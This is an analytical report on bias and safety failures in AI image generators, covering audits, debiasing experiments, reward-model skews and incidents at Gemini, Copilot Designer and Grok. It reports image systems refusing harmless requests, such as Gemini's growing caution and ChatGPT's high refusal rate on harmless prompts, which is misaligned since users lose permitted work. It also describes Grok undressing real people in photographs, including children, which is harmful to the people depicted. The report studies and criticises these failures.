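The broadest audit of recent systems covers a different trait, attractiveness. In *Generative AI Produces and Transmits Beauty Bias*, Alvero, Dennison and colleagues (2026) tested 27 generators released between 2022 and 2026, including GPT Image 2, Nano Banana 2 and Midjourney v8. Most prompts specified a race or nationality, a sex and an occupation, such as "a Nigerian female doctor". None mentioned looks, so the models determined how attractive each person appeared.

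This produced 51,300 faces, which the researchers compared with 89,435 photographs of real people. Three programs scored every face. Each had learned from human judgements of attractiveness, but from different people and photographs. The researchers expressed the gap between generated and real faces as

d = (average score of generated faces − average score of photographs) / standard deviation

The average gap across the 27 generators was 1.23 on the first program, 0.94 on the second and 0.43 on the third. The researchers also asked 550 American adults to rate 1,374 of the images from 1 to 7. Photographs averaged 3.10, and all 23 generators with enough rated images scored higher, by between 0.34 points (Stable Diffusion 3) and 2.06 points (GPT Image 1.5).

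The choice of baseline is a problem here too, because "real people" could mean many sets of photographs. The first program scored the generated faces 1.98 standard deviations above a collection of standardised portraits from Chicago but only 0.06 above a collection assembled for research on beauty. The exact size of the gap therefore means little, but its direction is more certain because the human raters scored every generator's faces above the pooled photographs.

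Attractiveness scores also varied with the race in the prompt. Averaged across the three programs, faces from prompts for white people scored highest. The top group differed between programs, and on one it was Korean faces, but the three lowest-scoring groups on every program were Ethiopian, Black and Nigerian faces, with Nigerian faces always last.

A bias toward white faces in the programs could explain these results, so Alvero and colleagues tested for it by running the programs on the photographs. The first program, which scores faces from 1 to 5, scored real white faces 0.23 points higher than real Black ones. For generated faces the gap was 0.61, so a constant bias in the program could account for little more than a third of it. The third program showed almost no gap for the photographs (0.03) but a gap of 0.17 for the generated faces.

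This check removes a fixed advantage for white faces, but a program could still give more credit for smooth skin or flattering light on a white face than on a Black one. I am therefore less certain of the racial ranking than of the general finding that generated faces are more attractive than photographed ones, which rests directly on human ratings. The ranking is still a serious warning, because the first two programs scored white faces above Black and Nigerian ones for all 27 generators. Alvero and colleagues also ran an experiment on whether such faces affect hiring decisions.

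### Violent and sexual images from harmless prompts

Most audits of violent, sexual or hateful content begin with prompts that invite it. *Unsafe Diffusion* (Qu, Shen and colleagues, 2023) tested four generators and classified 14.56% of the images as unsafe, with the highest rate, 18.92%, for Stable Diffusion. These percentages do not describe ordinary use. The prompts came from 4chan, a forum popular with the far right, and from the website Lexica, as Koltermann (2023) explains in *AI image generators as drivers of unsafe images?*, an article published by Qu's research institute. The definition of "unsafe" was also broad, covering political images as well as sexual, violent, disturbing and hateful ones.

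Later studies have mostly kept to provocative prompts. *When Understanding Becomes a Risk* (2026) uses 1,184 prompts chosen to elicit unsafe content. For *Harmful Content Generation in Text-to-Image Models* (2026), researchers turned news captions into unsafe prompts for five open models, and people judged 1,500 of the resulting images. They found harmful content in 89.2% of the images from prompts for gore and 47.6% of those from prompts for sexual content. Such rates help to estimate what an abuser could get from a model, but not how often harmless prompts produce harmful images.

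The best measurement for harmless prompts comes from an experiment on training data. Friedrich, Helff and colleagues (2026), in *No Safe Dose*, trained the same generator several times on datasets with different shares of unsafe images. They then gave each version 1,000 harmless prompts and 9,000 written to elicit unsafe content, and a classifier judged the results. The four versions trained on about 8 million images gave these results:

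| Unsafe images in training data | Flagged images, harmless prompts | Flagged images, provocative prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.2% | 18.3% |
| 1.2% | 0.9% | 22.8% |
| 5% | 1.0% | 28.2% |
| 9.6% | 0.5% | 29.2% |

With harmless prompts, the classifier flagged about 1% of the images as unsafe, whatever the training data contained. Friedrich and colleagues consider this within the classifier's error, so the true rate could be well below 1%. With provocative prompts, models trained on more unsafe images produced more unsafe images, although a model trained on none still produced many.

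Friedrich and colleagues conclude that contaminated training data are "invisible to benign users". That is a fair reading of the figures for these models, but 1,000 prompts are too few to support it in general. A problem that affected one harmless request in 10,000 would probably not have appeared in the test. In a service that generates 3 billion images a week, it would affect 300,000 of them.

The researchers also trained these models themselves, mostly on images made by other generators, and tested them without a commercial product's prompt rewriting or filters. Commercial models can return suggestive pictures for innocent prompts, as the early version of DALL·E 3 did, but none of these studies measures how often a current product does so.

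Friedrich and colleagues also tested 17 open-weight models released between October 2022 and early 2026. The share of images flagged as unsafe rose by about 6 percentage points a year. The shares showing self-harm and hate rose most steeply, while the share showing nudity stayed flat. Because nine-tenths of the prompts were provocative, the trend shows that newer open models comply with such requests more often or more realistically, not that ordinary users now see more unwanted nudity.

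### What the labels can and cannot support

Every percentage in these audits depends on how a person or program labels the images. The most common objection concerns gender. DeepFace has only two gender labels, "man" and "woman", so it assigns one of them to an androgynous face and can never report a non-binary person. An audit that relies on it can find equal numbers of men and women in a set of images that leaves out non-binary people entirely. The label also describes only how a face looks to the software, since a generated person has no gender identity.

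Software trained on photographs may make more mistakes on generated faces. Gupta and Brown checked for this by having one of them label 50 of the images by hand, and those labels matched DeepFace's on 48. With so small a sample, the true error rate could be anywhere from under 1% to about 14%. They also used a setting that makes DeepFace return a label even when it can't find a face, so its labels may be unreliable for images such as a firefighter in a mask.

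Errors of this size would not overturn the main result. If half of the people in the 8,000 images were women, DeepFace would have had to label more than half of those women as men to reach a male share of 76.4%. Mistakes that affected men and women equally would push that share towards 50%, making the skew look smaller than it is. The results for occupations close to an even split are less secure. Gupta and Brown treat 16 of their 80 combinations of model and occupation as only indicative.

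Small samples can exaggerate bias even when every label is correct. Klassert and colleagues generated four images per prompt with each model. If a coin toss decided the gender of the person in each image, all four people would have the same gender one time in eight. An auditor who looked at one such set, or a user who posted it online, could easily mistake it for a stereotype.

Automated scores and human ratings of attractiveness sometimes change in opposite directions. Across three versions of Midjourney, the gap between generated and photographed faces shrank from 0.88 to 0.77 to 0.36 in the automated scores, but grew from 0.97 to 1.57 to 1.62 points on the seven-point scale used by human raters. The automated scores also showed no gap, or a negative one, for Nano Banana 2, Nano Banana Pro and Grok Image, while people rated the faces from all three above photographs. Alvero and colleagues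 had decided in advance that their main program's scores should correlate with human ratings at 0.50 or better. The correlation was 0.48, so they rely on the human ratings for claims about how attractive people find the faces.

Human judgement also has limits. All of Alvero and colleagues' raters were American adults. Klassert and colleagues invited visitors to a website to compare sets of images from two models and vote on which was less biased. In English, Midjourney v6.1 ranked above DALL·E 3, although 70% of Midjourney's faces were white, compared with 43% of DALL·E 3's. But the two scores were almost equal, and the whole English ranking is based on 251 comparisons among five models. Voters see at most four pictures from each model, so they are also unlikely to notice a skew that appears only across hundreds.

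Safety classifiers vary even more, because they apply different policies. When Friedrich and colleagues ran four of them on the same generated images, the classifiers flagged between 9.2% and 19.3% as unsafe. On the training images, one flagged 1.2% and another 12.8%. All four flagged the fewest images from the model trained without unsafe images, so the classifiers are more useful for comparing models than for stating how dangerous a single model is.

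Counting the people in images can also miss how a model depicts them. *Strike a POSE* (2026) compared images from prompts that explicitly requested men or women in the same 20 occupations. It also tested a correction that narrowed the gap between how often men and women were shown doing the job, partly by showing men at work less often. Reducing the men's rate improves the score but does little for how women are depicted.

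### One result, several possible causes

Suppose two products both show equal numbers of male and female doctors. The first has a generator that draws them equally. The second has a generator that draws 90% men, and a language model that adds "female" to about 44% of the requests before they reach it. The second product's share of women is then

0.44 + 0.56 × 0.10 ≈ 0.50

An auditor who sees only the finished images can't tell these products apart. But if a company licensed the second generator without its language model, nine of every ten pictures its customers got would show men.

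The explanations for real results are uncertain in the same way. Balestri suggests that Google may have overcorrected for a historical bias towards men, while OpenAI's model may follow its web data more closely. Both explanations are plausible, but his audit did not test them. Alvero and colleagues point out that successive releases differ in training data, preference tuning, filtering and architecture all at once. The attractive faces could come from datasets that developers selected with an aesthetic predictor, later tuning towards images that people like, or both.

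Friedrich and colleagues could identify a cause because they changed one part at a time. Adding unsafe images to the training data raised the share of generated images that were flagged. When they kept the filtered data but replaced the text encoder with one trained to avoid unsafe concepts, that share fell from 16.6% to 9.6% across all 10,000 prompts. Outside auditors of GPT Image 2 or Nano Banana 2 cannot change the data or the encoder, so they can show that the images are skewed but not which stage caused the skew.

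## Experiments on the components around the image generator

Unlike outside auditors, researchers who work with open-weight models can separate the effects of the generator from those of the software around it. They run the same generator twice and change one component between the runs.

Park, An and colleagues (2025), in *Aligned but Stereotypical?*, did this with the system prompt. They first ran a broader comparison of eight models. Four (Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium and Large, FLUX.1-dev and FLUX.1-Kontext) process prompts with older text encoders such as CLIP and T5. The other four (SANA 1.5, Qwen-Image, FLUX.2 and OmniGen2) use a language model that can follow instructions.

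The researchers wrote 1,024 prompts at four levels of detail. The first level is a bare occupation, such as "a botanist". The second adds one trait ("an Asian botanist") and the third adds an activity ("an Asian botanist is listening to music"). For the fourth, a language model expanded the bare occupation into a long description. Each model made 10,240 images, ten per prompt.

Another model labelled the gender, age, ethnicity and appearance of the people in the images. The researchers used these labels to calculate a bias score from 0, where every category appears equally often, to 1, the largest possible imbalance. They left out any trait the prompt specified.

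The systems with language models produced more skewed images on average at every level of detail, and their images also matched the prompts better. This comparison is weak evidence about the effect of the language model because the two groups also differ in training data, size and design. The ranking also depends on the method. When GPT-4o did the labelling, FLUX.1-Kontext, from the older group, scored 0.886 and SANA 1.5 scored 0.859. On another benchmark, *HoloFair* (2026), SANA 1.5 was slightly more diverse than Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, though the margins of error overlap.

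### Removing the system prompt

Park and colleagues' second experiment is more convincing. They ran the same system with and without its system prompt, so the training data, the language model and the generator stayed the same. Any consistent difference must come from the system prompt.

They first looked at the numbers that the language model passes to the generator. For each bare occupation they calculated

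gender association = cos(male words, occupation) − cos(female words, occupation)

where cos is the cosine similarity that LAION also used for its captions. A result of 0 means that the occupation is equally close to words such as "man" and words such as "woman". Without the system prompt, the results moved closer to 0, before the generator had drawn anything.

The researchers then had the language model turn its internal representation back into text. When the system prompt was included, this text often contained words that nobody had typed, such as "he" or "woman". These words were much rarer without the system prompt. The demographics in the decoded text matched those in the finished image 64% of the time.

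The 64% match rate is less impressive than it sounds, because some matches would occur by chance. If 80% of the texts and 80% of the images depicted men, and the two were unrelated, 68% would still match (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). The 64% covers more traits than gender, so its chance rate will differ, but that rate is needed to interpret the result. The decoded text is also only a diagnostic tool, because these generators generally work from the numbers, not the text.

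The images themselves changed only a little. These are the average bias scores:

| Instructions to the language model | Qwen-Image | SANA 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Default system prompt | 0.902 | 0.876 |
| No system prompt | 0.890 | 0.867 |
| New system prompt for each request (FairPro) | 0.844 | 0.790 |

For gender alone, SANA's score rose slightly without the system prompt, from 0.906 to 0.916. The prompt adds to the skew, but most of the skew remains without it. That remainder must come from the language model's training, the generator or the generator's data.

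FairPro, in the last row, is Park and colleagues' remedy. Before each image, the language model identifies stereotypes the user's prompt might trigger and writes a new system prompt for that request. If the user asks for "a male art teacher", the teacher stays male, but his age and ethnicity may vary. The extra step makes Qwen-Image about 5% slower and SANA 23% slower, and barely changes their scores on a standard test of how well images follow prompts.

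A fixed instruction to be fair increased bias. For prompts that named only an occupation, the bias score rose from 0.859 to 0.880 in Qwen-Image and from 0.857 to 0.872 in SANA. A developer who adds a sentence about diversity to the system prompt and doesn't check the images could easily miss this. Even FairPro's scores are high, though a score of 0 would require equal numbers of people from seven ethnic categories, which no real country has.

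### What rewriting does to a prompt

In some products the language model also rewrites the text of the prompt, and it can add a trait at this step too. When Park and colleagues used a language model to expand prompts that named only an occupation, it inserted details such as "his", "woman" and "late 40s".

DALL·E 3 did much the same with prompts about people of different nationalities, according to *Text-to-Image Models and Their Representation of People from Different Nationalities* (2025). Its rewritten prompts often specified gender, ethnicity and age, and added the word "traditional" to 88% of the prompts about cooking. A user who asks for a Peruvian making dinner could therefore get a folk costume and an open fire that they didn't ask for.

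Automatic prompt rewriting can also reduce a user's control over the image. The newsletter article *ChatGPT image bias* (Popular AI, 2026) describes a study with 1,891 participants, some of whom had to reproduce a target picture with DALL·E 2 or DALL·E 3. DALL·E 3 did better, but automatic rewriting reduced its advantage by 58%. The task required precision, so the result may not hold for users with only a rough idea of what they want.

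Whether rewriting can remove a stereotype depends on what the rewriter knows. Dai, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *IMPLICIT-Bench*, tested this with 1,831 scenes in which Qwen-Image tended to draw a stereotype. They scored the images with

S = 100 × average of Y × (1 − b/5)

where Y is 1 if the image still shows the requested scene and 0 if it does not, and b is the strength of the stereotype from 0 to 5. An image therefore earns nothing for avoiding a stereotype by showing something else.

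| Prompt given to Qwen-Image | S |
|---|---|
| Original | 27.4 |
| Rewritten to be less stereotypical, with no further information | 26.6 |
| Rewritten with a stereotype looked up in a database | 30.3 |
| Rewritten with the stereotype for that scene | 36.0 |

For "a mover helping with relocation", the rewriter given no further information added work clothes but did not address gender. The database lookup found the right stereotype for only 40% of the prompts. The same model wrote the prompts and scored the images, which is a reason for caution. When a different model scored a sample, the stereotypes still became weaker, but no method clearly improved S.

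Naming the trait does not always work either. Dai and colleagues also explicitly requested both the stereotype and its opposite. In the scenes where Qwen-Image's default was strongest, it followed 97% of the requests for the stereotype but only 54% of the requests for the opposite. When the prompt specified "a woman mover", it drew a man in every sample. Stable Diffusion 3, which the researchers had not used to choose the scenes, followed 96% and 38%, respectively.

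Image generators don't always follow prompts, which limits what a company can achieve by adding words to them. Suppose a generator draws only men unless the prompt asks for a woman, and follows 54% of those requests. If the language model adds "woman" to half the prompts, only 27% of the pictures will show women.

### Diversity instructions and historical accuracy

OpenAI has deliberately altered requests for images of people since at least July 2022, when it announced a change to DALL·E 2 for prompts that left out race or gender. By December 2023, according to Popular AI, ChatGPT's instructions included a rule to assign different ancestries with "EQUAL probability". The rule was gone a month later.

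Giving each race and gender equal probability makes sense for a picture of a doctor, but it makes images of historical groups such as Vikings inaccurate, as happened with Google's Gemini in 2024. In *The Factuality Tax of Diversity-Intervened Text-to-Image Generation*, Wan, Wu and colleagues (2024) measured this problem using 756 groups of people from historical events. GPT-4o used Wikipedia articles to label the races or genders in each group. Two people checked 130 of the entries and found about 93% of the labels correct.

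DALL·E 3 and Stable Diffusion 2 then drew each group with and without an added request for diversity. Software sorted the faces into seven racial categories, and the researchers counted how many categories each image correctly included or left out. For DALL·E 3, this accuracy fell from 64.9% to about 56.5%. They also calculated

excess diversity = (groups in the image − groups in the record) / 7

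which rose from 19.0% to 28.4% with one wording of the request and 31.0% with another. Multiplied by seven, this means that an average image had 1.3 racial groups too many without the request and 2.0 or 2.2 too many with it. DALL·E 3 therefore overstated diversity even before anybody asked for it. Its own prompt rewriting may be responsible, or the software may have mislabelled some faces.

The paper's main figure, a 182% increase in divergence from the historical record, is a poor measure of the size of the effect. It averages DALL·E 3's increases of 50% and 63% for race with increases of more than 300% for gender, where the starting value was very low. The gender results also look unreliable, because for one request the paper lists four identical scores for Stable Diffusion and DALL·E 3, which suggests a copying error.

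Wan and colleagues addressed this by retrieving facts about who took part in the event and adding them to the instructions. This raised DALL·E 3's racial accuracy to about 69%, higher than without any request for diversity, and reduced the excess to about one group. However, both the retrieved facts and the correct answers came from Wikipedia. The method would probably help less with events that Wikipedia covers badly.

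A product can also fail by showing too little diversity, so Friedrich, Welsch and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Overcorrection*, tested for both errors. Their 60 subjects include 20 whose gender and race may vary, such as "farmer", 20 with a fixed gender, such as "pope", and 20 with a fixed race, such as "samurai". They used two measures:

precision = correct labels / labels in the images

recall = correct labels / labels that could correctly appear

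An image of a female pope lowers precision, and a set of images that shows only white men as farmers lowers recall. Most generators had high precision and low recall. Adobe Firefly had the highest recall but made more inappropriate changes.

The best results came from Stable Diffusion 3.5 with a language model that first selected the traits that could vary and then wrote them into the prompt. This fits the finding in *IMPLICIT-Bench* that a rewriter needs the relevant trait to be specified. But the benchmark used to measure these results is small and depends on the researchers' judgments about which traits are fixed. They list "olympic medal winner" among the subjects with a fixed race, which is hard to defend.

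Other attempts have had side effects. *FairImagen* (2025) adjusts the encoded prompt rather than its wording. The resulting images still showed too many women in roles that only men had held, and stronger settings could change the background and style. In *Can we Debias Social Stereotypes in AI-Generated Images?* (2025), refining the prompts reduced a stereotype score by about 61%, but users found that the new images could be less relevant to the request.

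*DebiasPI* (2025) reports a strange side effect of giving DALL·E 3 a list of racial or gender traits to use. In 93 of 200 cases, the model drew two panels showing a person before and after career success. Skin tone differed between the panels in 14 of these images, and it was lighter after success every time. If lighter and darker were equally likely, the chance of this would be 1 in 16,384. These images would look diverse in a count of skin tones, even though they associate success with lighter skin.

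### Should a product change what the user left open?

These methods assume that a product should adjust traits the user did not mention. The main argument for this is that the system has to fill in these traits anyway, and if the company does nothing, they will depend on the generator's training. In 2025, OpenAI said it aimed to show a broader range of people than the most common demographics while following users' explicit preferences. It accepted that the result might not match particular cultures or places.

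Popular AI argues that users then have to correct choices about whom to depict that they never asked the product to make. It also points out that equal shares of several ancestries cannot match every country, profession and historical setting. Wan and colleagues' results support the point about historical settings.

*Where Fact Ends and Fairness Begins* (2025) proves mathematically that factuality and fairness trade off. For example, one set of pictures of pilots cannot match both the US workforce and an even split. A product could choose between them according to what each user needs, but the prompt may not reveal that need, since a statistician and a careers adviser might both type "a photo of a pilot".

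Another option is to let users decide what varies. *Varif.ai to Vary and Verify User-Driven Diversity in Scalable Image Generation* (2025) describes a tool in which a language model suggests traits that could vary and possible values for each. This gives control to users who want it, but someone still has to set the default for those who don't choose.

The objections are strongest against hidden changes and rules that apply to every prompt, and much weaker against a system that varies a doctor's ethnicity but not a medieval pope's and shows the user the revised prompt. OpenAI already returns the revised text to developers who use its image tool, so at least showing the revision is technically easy.

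### Models of taste

After initial training, many developers use a reward model to improve the images. It learns from people's choices between pictures and scores new ones. Developers can use the score to select the best of several images, to steer an image as the system makes it, or to train the generator further (preference tuning). LAION's aesthetic predictor does a similar job when developers use it to filter training data.

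Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Bias at the End of the Score*, tested the steering method on three generators. They left each generator unchanged and adjusted only the random noise from which an image starts:

new noise = old noise + step size × gradient of the score

The gradient is the direction in which the score rises fastest. (The full formula also has a term that keeps the noise close to its normal form.) Repeating this step should produce a better picture of the same scene.

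With a reward model called PickScore, the pictures also became more sexual. The share of pictures that a classifier marked as unsuitable for work rose by 19 percentage points for women and 7 for men, although the prompts described ordinary activities such as holding a mobile phone.

In a second test, the researchers searched for noise that would produce, for example, an Asian woman from the prompt "a photo of a doctor". They then optimised the image with the same neutral prompt. Software classified 89% of the non-White people as White after optimisation with the reward model HPS, 76% with ImageReward and 36% with CLIP. People who were White at the start nearly always stayed White.

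When the researchers reversed the procedure and lowered the HPS score, the people in the images mostly kept their original race. The direction of the score therefore matters, and the earlier changes in race did not occur merely because the generator started from unusual noise, where any disturbance might return it to its usual output. The exact percentages are less certain because the race classifier used CLIP and HPS is an adapted version of CLIP, so optimising for HPS may have caused errors in the classifier.

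*Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards* (Mannering, Huang and Prügel-Bennett, 2026) tested preference tuning by further training Stable Diffusion 1.5 with a version of HPS, and a smaller face generator with PickScore. In both, the predicted attractiveness of the faces tended to rise during training, and the faces became noticeably younger and more female. This makes tuning a more plausible source of the attractive faces that Alvero and colleagues found in commercial products.

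In another experiment, Mannering and colleagues asked for "a photo of an unattractive face" and optimised the starting noise with HPS. The average attractiveness of one generator's faces rose from 0.15 to 0.87 on a scale from 0 to 1. HPS is meant to give higher scores to images that match the prompt, but here the score rose as the images matched the prompt less.

The preference seems to begin with the people who rate the images. Mannering and colleagues had 47 participants rank sets of four faces, all presented as AI-generated. Two faces in each set were real photographs, and the researchers compared only those, so flaws in generated images could not explain the result. Participants tended to give the higher rank to the face they found more attractive. The effect was smaller but still present when the researchers asked them to judge image quality instead of aesthetic preference. *From Preferences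 to Prejudice* (2025), which is mainly about video, also traces gender and ethnic preferences from human ratings to reward models.

The effect on gender depends on the reward model and how developers use it. Mannering and colleagues' tuned models generated more images of women, while in Abdel Magid and colleagues' test, optimisation with ImageReward changed more than 39% of depicted women into men. A company that replaces its reward model could therefore change who appears in its pictures without changing the training images or the system prompt.

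Mannering and colleagues also tried to correct the scores by estimating how much each reward model favours attractive faces and subtracting that amount. For one reward model and one generator, this reduced the correlation between attractiveness and score from 0.33 to 0.09. The corrected scores are fairer, but the more important test would be to tune a generator with them and look at the faces it produces.

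### Errors of safety classifiers

An accurate safety classifier can still block more harmless requests than harmful ones, because harmful requests are rare. In this invented example, a product receives a million requests, of which 0.5% are harmful. The classifier catches 95% of the harmful requests and wrongly blocks 1% of the others, so it blocks 4,750 harmful requests and 9,950 harmless ones.

| | Harmful | Harmless | Total |
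|---|---|---|---|
| Requests | 5,000 | 995,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Blocked | 4,750 | 9,950 | 14,700 |
| Allowed | 250 | 985,050 | 985,300 |

Of the 14,700 blocked requests, 9,950 are harmless, or about two-thirds. If 5% of all requests were harmful, only one in six requests blocked by the same classifier would be harmless. This share depends on how common harmful requests are, so a company cannot judge a classifier by it alone.

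An overall error rate can also hide a large difference between groups. Suppose a tenth of the harmless requests mention a particular minority, and the classifier blocks 4% of these and 0.67% of the rest. The overall rate is still 1%, but requests that mention the minority are six times as likely to be blocked.

Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *OVERT*, measured both kinds of error in five systems. They used 1,800 harmless prompts that look risky and 1,785 that are harmful. A safe response to a harmful prompt is either a refusal or a harmless image. All the figures below are percentages:

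| System | Harmless prompts refused, all categories | Safe responses to harmful prompts, all categories | Safe responses, sexual content | Safe responses, discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imagen 3 | 29.1 | 57.5 | 100.0 | 40.2 |
| DALL·E 3, developer interface | 18.5 | 67.4 | 99.5 | 27.8 |
| DALL·E 3, ChatGPT | 51.7 | 82.5 | 100.0 | 68.0 |
| FLUX1.1 Pro | 35.9 | 62.2 | 100.0 | 69.6 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 2.0 | 19.5 | 39.7 | 19.1 |

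DALL·E 3 refused almost three times as many harmless prompts in ChatGPT as through the developer interface, though both use the same generator. Cheng and colleagues suspect that ChatGPT applies a stricter policy to the same filters. This comparison is more informative than the refusal rates themselves, which do not describe everyday use because the researchers selected prompts that another model often refused.

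Systems that handled harmful prompts more safely also tended to refuse more harmless ones. But strictness does not explain every mistake, because FLUX1.1 Pro and DALL·E 3 in ChatGPT refused more of the harmless prompts about illegal activities than of the harmful ones.

Four of the five systems stopped nearly all the sexual content but missed many discriminatory images. One likely reason is that discrimination, unlike nudity, is often apparent only when the picture and prompt are considered together. Stable Diffusion's optional filter compares pictures with a short list of forbidden concepts, most of them sexual, so it was unlikely to catch much else.

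Classifiers also label some individual images differently than people do. In *When Understanding Becomes a Risk*, three classifiers matched human labels on 59.0%, 73.5% and 89.2% of the same 400 images. Human labels are also an imperfect standard. *Whose View of Safety?* (2025) compares safety ratings by people of different genders, ages and ethnicities for images from prompts such as "woman in maid outfit". A classifier trained on an average of such ratings could block images that one group finds harmless and allow images that another finds degrading.

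There is little evidence on whose harmless requests fail most often. Balestri cites earlier tests of ChatGPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash in which moderation was stricter for sexual and female-specific content than for violent and male-specific content. This stricter moderation may prevent sexualised pictures of women, but it could also block an illustration for a breast cancer leaflet.

Dai and colleagues found a possible example in Google's Nano Banana 2, which returned no image for 21.2% of their neutral prompts, compared with 0.3% for OpenAI's GPT Image 2. Most of the failures involved prompts from the race, religion and profession categories. Some may have been technical faults, but those would not normally cluster by subject. A better test would use harmless prompts that differ only in the group they name and compare how often the product refuses each one.

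## Reports of incidents in released products

Outsiders investigating a failure in a released product start with the images that users share and often depend on the company for an explanation, whereas researchers running an experiment choose the prompts and know which component they changed. Three incidents are better documented than most: those involving Google's Gemini in February 2024, Microsoft's Copilot Designer a few weeks later, and Grok, the chatbot inside the social network X, from late December 2025.

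### Gemini's Vikings and Nazi soldiers

In early February 2024, Google added image generation to its Gemini chatbot, formerly called Bard. Gizmodo (2024) reported that Gemini drew Black Vikings and Black Nazi soldiers and appeared to refuse requests for pictures of white people. Critics including Elon Musk called the product "woke". Google suspended the feature on 22 February, three weeks after launch, as Morris reported in *Google halts Gemini AI image tool weeks after launch* (2024).

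The next day Prabhakar Raghavan, the executive in charge of Google Search and advertising, published an explanation, *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* (2024). He wrote that Google had tuned Gemini to show a wide range of people, but that this tuning "failed to account for cases that should clearly not show a range" (quoted in Engadget's *Google explains why Gemini's image generation feature overcorrected for diversity*). He said the model had also become "way more cautious" over time and refused prompts that were not offensive. He denied that Google had wanted Gemini to refuse pictures of any group.

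Raghavan's account of the historical images is credible, because researchers who added requests for diversity to DALL·E 3's prompts got the same kind of error. The risk was also foreseeable, since OpenAI had dropped a rule about equal shares of ancestries from ChatGPT's instructions weeks before Google launched its feature.

His account of the refusals is less complete. General over-caution would explain why Gemini refused harmless prompts, but not why requests for white people seemed to fail more often than requests for other groups. If that difference was real, something in the system treated the word "white" as more sensitive than comparable words. Screenshots alone cannot establish whether it was real; that would take a controlled test.

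The word "tuned" also leaves open which component was at fault. Google may have trained the model further, added an instruction to the system prompt or had a language model rewrite users' requests. A developer can delete an instruction in minutes, but retraining takes much longer. Whichever method it used, Google introduced the fault while trying to correct something else. The fault therefore belongs mainly to the integration stage, although a skew from the data stage probably prompted the tuning. Users contributed little, since asking for a picture of a Viking is ordinary use.

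Google responded by stopping Gemini from generating images of people while it tested the feature internally. It warned that Gemini might still produce inaccurate images afterwards, according to Android Central's *Google explains what went wrong with Gemini's AI image generation*. The suspension prevented more images of Black Nazi soldiers, but it also blocked ordinary requests, such as for a picture of a doctor. Google's newer image models do generate people.

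It is harder to say who was harmed. A picture of a Black man in a Nazi uniform shows a member of a group the regime persecuted as one of its soldiers, which is a representational harm if somebody takes the image seriously. But people mostly shared these pictures as examples of a mistake, so probably few viewers thought they were historically accurate.

### An engineer's complaints about Copilot Designer

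Microsoft's Copilot Designer used OpenAI's DALL·E 3 to generate images. Shane Jones, an engineer who had worked at Microsoft for about six years, spent months looking for weaknesses in it, a practice called red-teaming. He reported his findings to the company in December 2023. According to Windows Central, his examples included demons about to eat an infant, Darth Vader next to mutilated children, and women kneeling in their underwear beside a car crash. GZERO Media's *Troubling images plague Microsoft’s Copilot* also lists teenagers with assault rifles, underage drinking, Disney-branded handguns, and Elsa from the film *Frozen* in the ruins of Gaza.

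In January 2024 Jones warned that flaws in DALL·E 3 made it easy to create violent or sexual images, and alleged that Microsoft's lawyers had blocked his attempts to tell the public. He met US Senate staff in February. On 6 March he wrote to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects American consumers, and to Microsoft's board. The FTC confirmed that it had received his letter but would not comment further, according to Fortune (2024).

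Jones complained that people could misuse the product. His letter, which CNN quotes, also listed among the product's most serious risks that it could "add harmful content despite a benign request from the user". He objected, too, that Microsoft marketed it as safe, including for children.

Most of what is known about Microsoft's response comes from Jones. According to Engadget's *Microsoft engineer who raised concerns about Copilot image creator pens letter*, he wrote that he had repeatedly urged the company to withdraw Copilot Designer until it had better safeguards, and that Microsoft had refused. He then asked for disclosures to be added to the product.

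Journalists at CNBC tried the tool and got similar pictures, so it is very unlikely that Jones invented his examples or encountered a brief malfunction. But these results are weak evidence of how often an ordinary user would have seen such an image, because Jones and the journalists were all looking for failures, and it is impossible to tell from the pictures alone how many attempts they took.

The examples also seem to mix two faults. In some, the model produces content the user did not request, such as a woman in her underwear in response to a prompt for a car crash. In others, no safety classifier stops an image the user did request, such as teenagers with assault rifles. Only the first fault supports Jones's claim about benign requests, and telling the two apart requires the exact wording of every prompt.

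Jones thought the images were evidence about the training data. "There were not very many limits on what that model was capable of," he told CNBC (reprinted in IT Brew, 2024). The training data is a plausible source for the woman beside the car, since advertisers have long posed women next to cars and OpenAI had loosened its filters on sexual training images for DALL·E 3.

Prompt rewriting could also have added unwanted details, and wherever they came from, the checks on finished images let them through. Microsoft's choices mattered, since DALL·E 3 refused far more prompts in ChatGPT than in Microsoft's product. To locate the fault, Microsoft could have run Jones's prompts with the rewriting switched off and recorded how its classifiers scored each image, a test that nobody outside the company could run.

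### How Grok came to edit strangers' photographs

The Grok incident involved pictures of real people. Grok is made by xAI, now called SpaceX Super Intelligence, which belongs to the same group as X. In December 2025 the company let all users generate and edit images, according to Virginia's lawsuit as reported in OPB's *Sexual images from Elon Musk’s AI chatbot harmed consumers* (2026). People soon began replying to posts that contained a photograph, often of a woman, and asking Grok to undress her or put her in a bikini. Grok posted the results publicly. Some of the photographs were of children.

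Software that undresses people in photographs already existed, but image generation on X reduced the effort involved. Someone who uses a separate "nudify" app has to find it, save the victim's picture, upload it and then look for an audience. On X, a stranger could start with a picture in somebody else's post and circulate the altered version on the same network, as Popular AI explains in *Two states are suing Musk's AI companies over Grok's image generation* (2026). The altered picture could then reach the victim's friends and followers, who were already on X.

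The researcher Paul Bouchaud of AI Forensics, a European non-profit, collected 50,000 posts that asked Grok for images between 25 December and 1 January. AI Forensics' policy brief *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026) reports that 95% of these posts were replies to other people's posts and that 83% of the people asking appeared to be men. A reply does not prove that the person in the photograph objected.

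People had little control over whether Grok edited photographs of them. In January 2026, the attorneys general of 35 US states and territories demanded that X let its users control whether Grok could edit their content, according to a notice from the Oklahoma Attorney General (2026). Such a setting would not depend on a classifier recognising sexual requests. If X had switched editing off by default, the setting would also have protected users who had never heard of Grok.

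Grok's instructions were also permissive. According to Virginia, the published system prompt told Grok to "assume good intent" and stated that words such as "teenage" or "girl" do not necessarily mean that someone is underage. Both statements are reasonable in some conversations, but they are dangerous when a user supplies a photograph of an unknown girl and asks Grok to change her clothes.

xAI also advertised a "spicy mode" for explicit content, and it had few people to deal with the consequences. Internal documents suggest that Grok's safety team had two or three members for most of 2025, according to reporting that Vergnolle (2026) cites in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*. An outside estimate puts Grok's audience at the end of that year at 83.5 million people a month.

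### Three estimates of the scale

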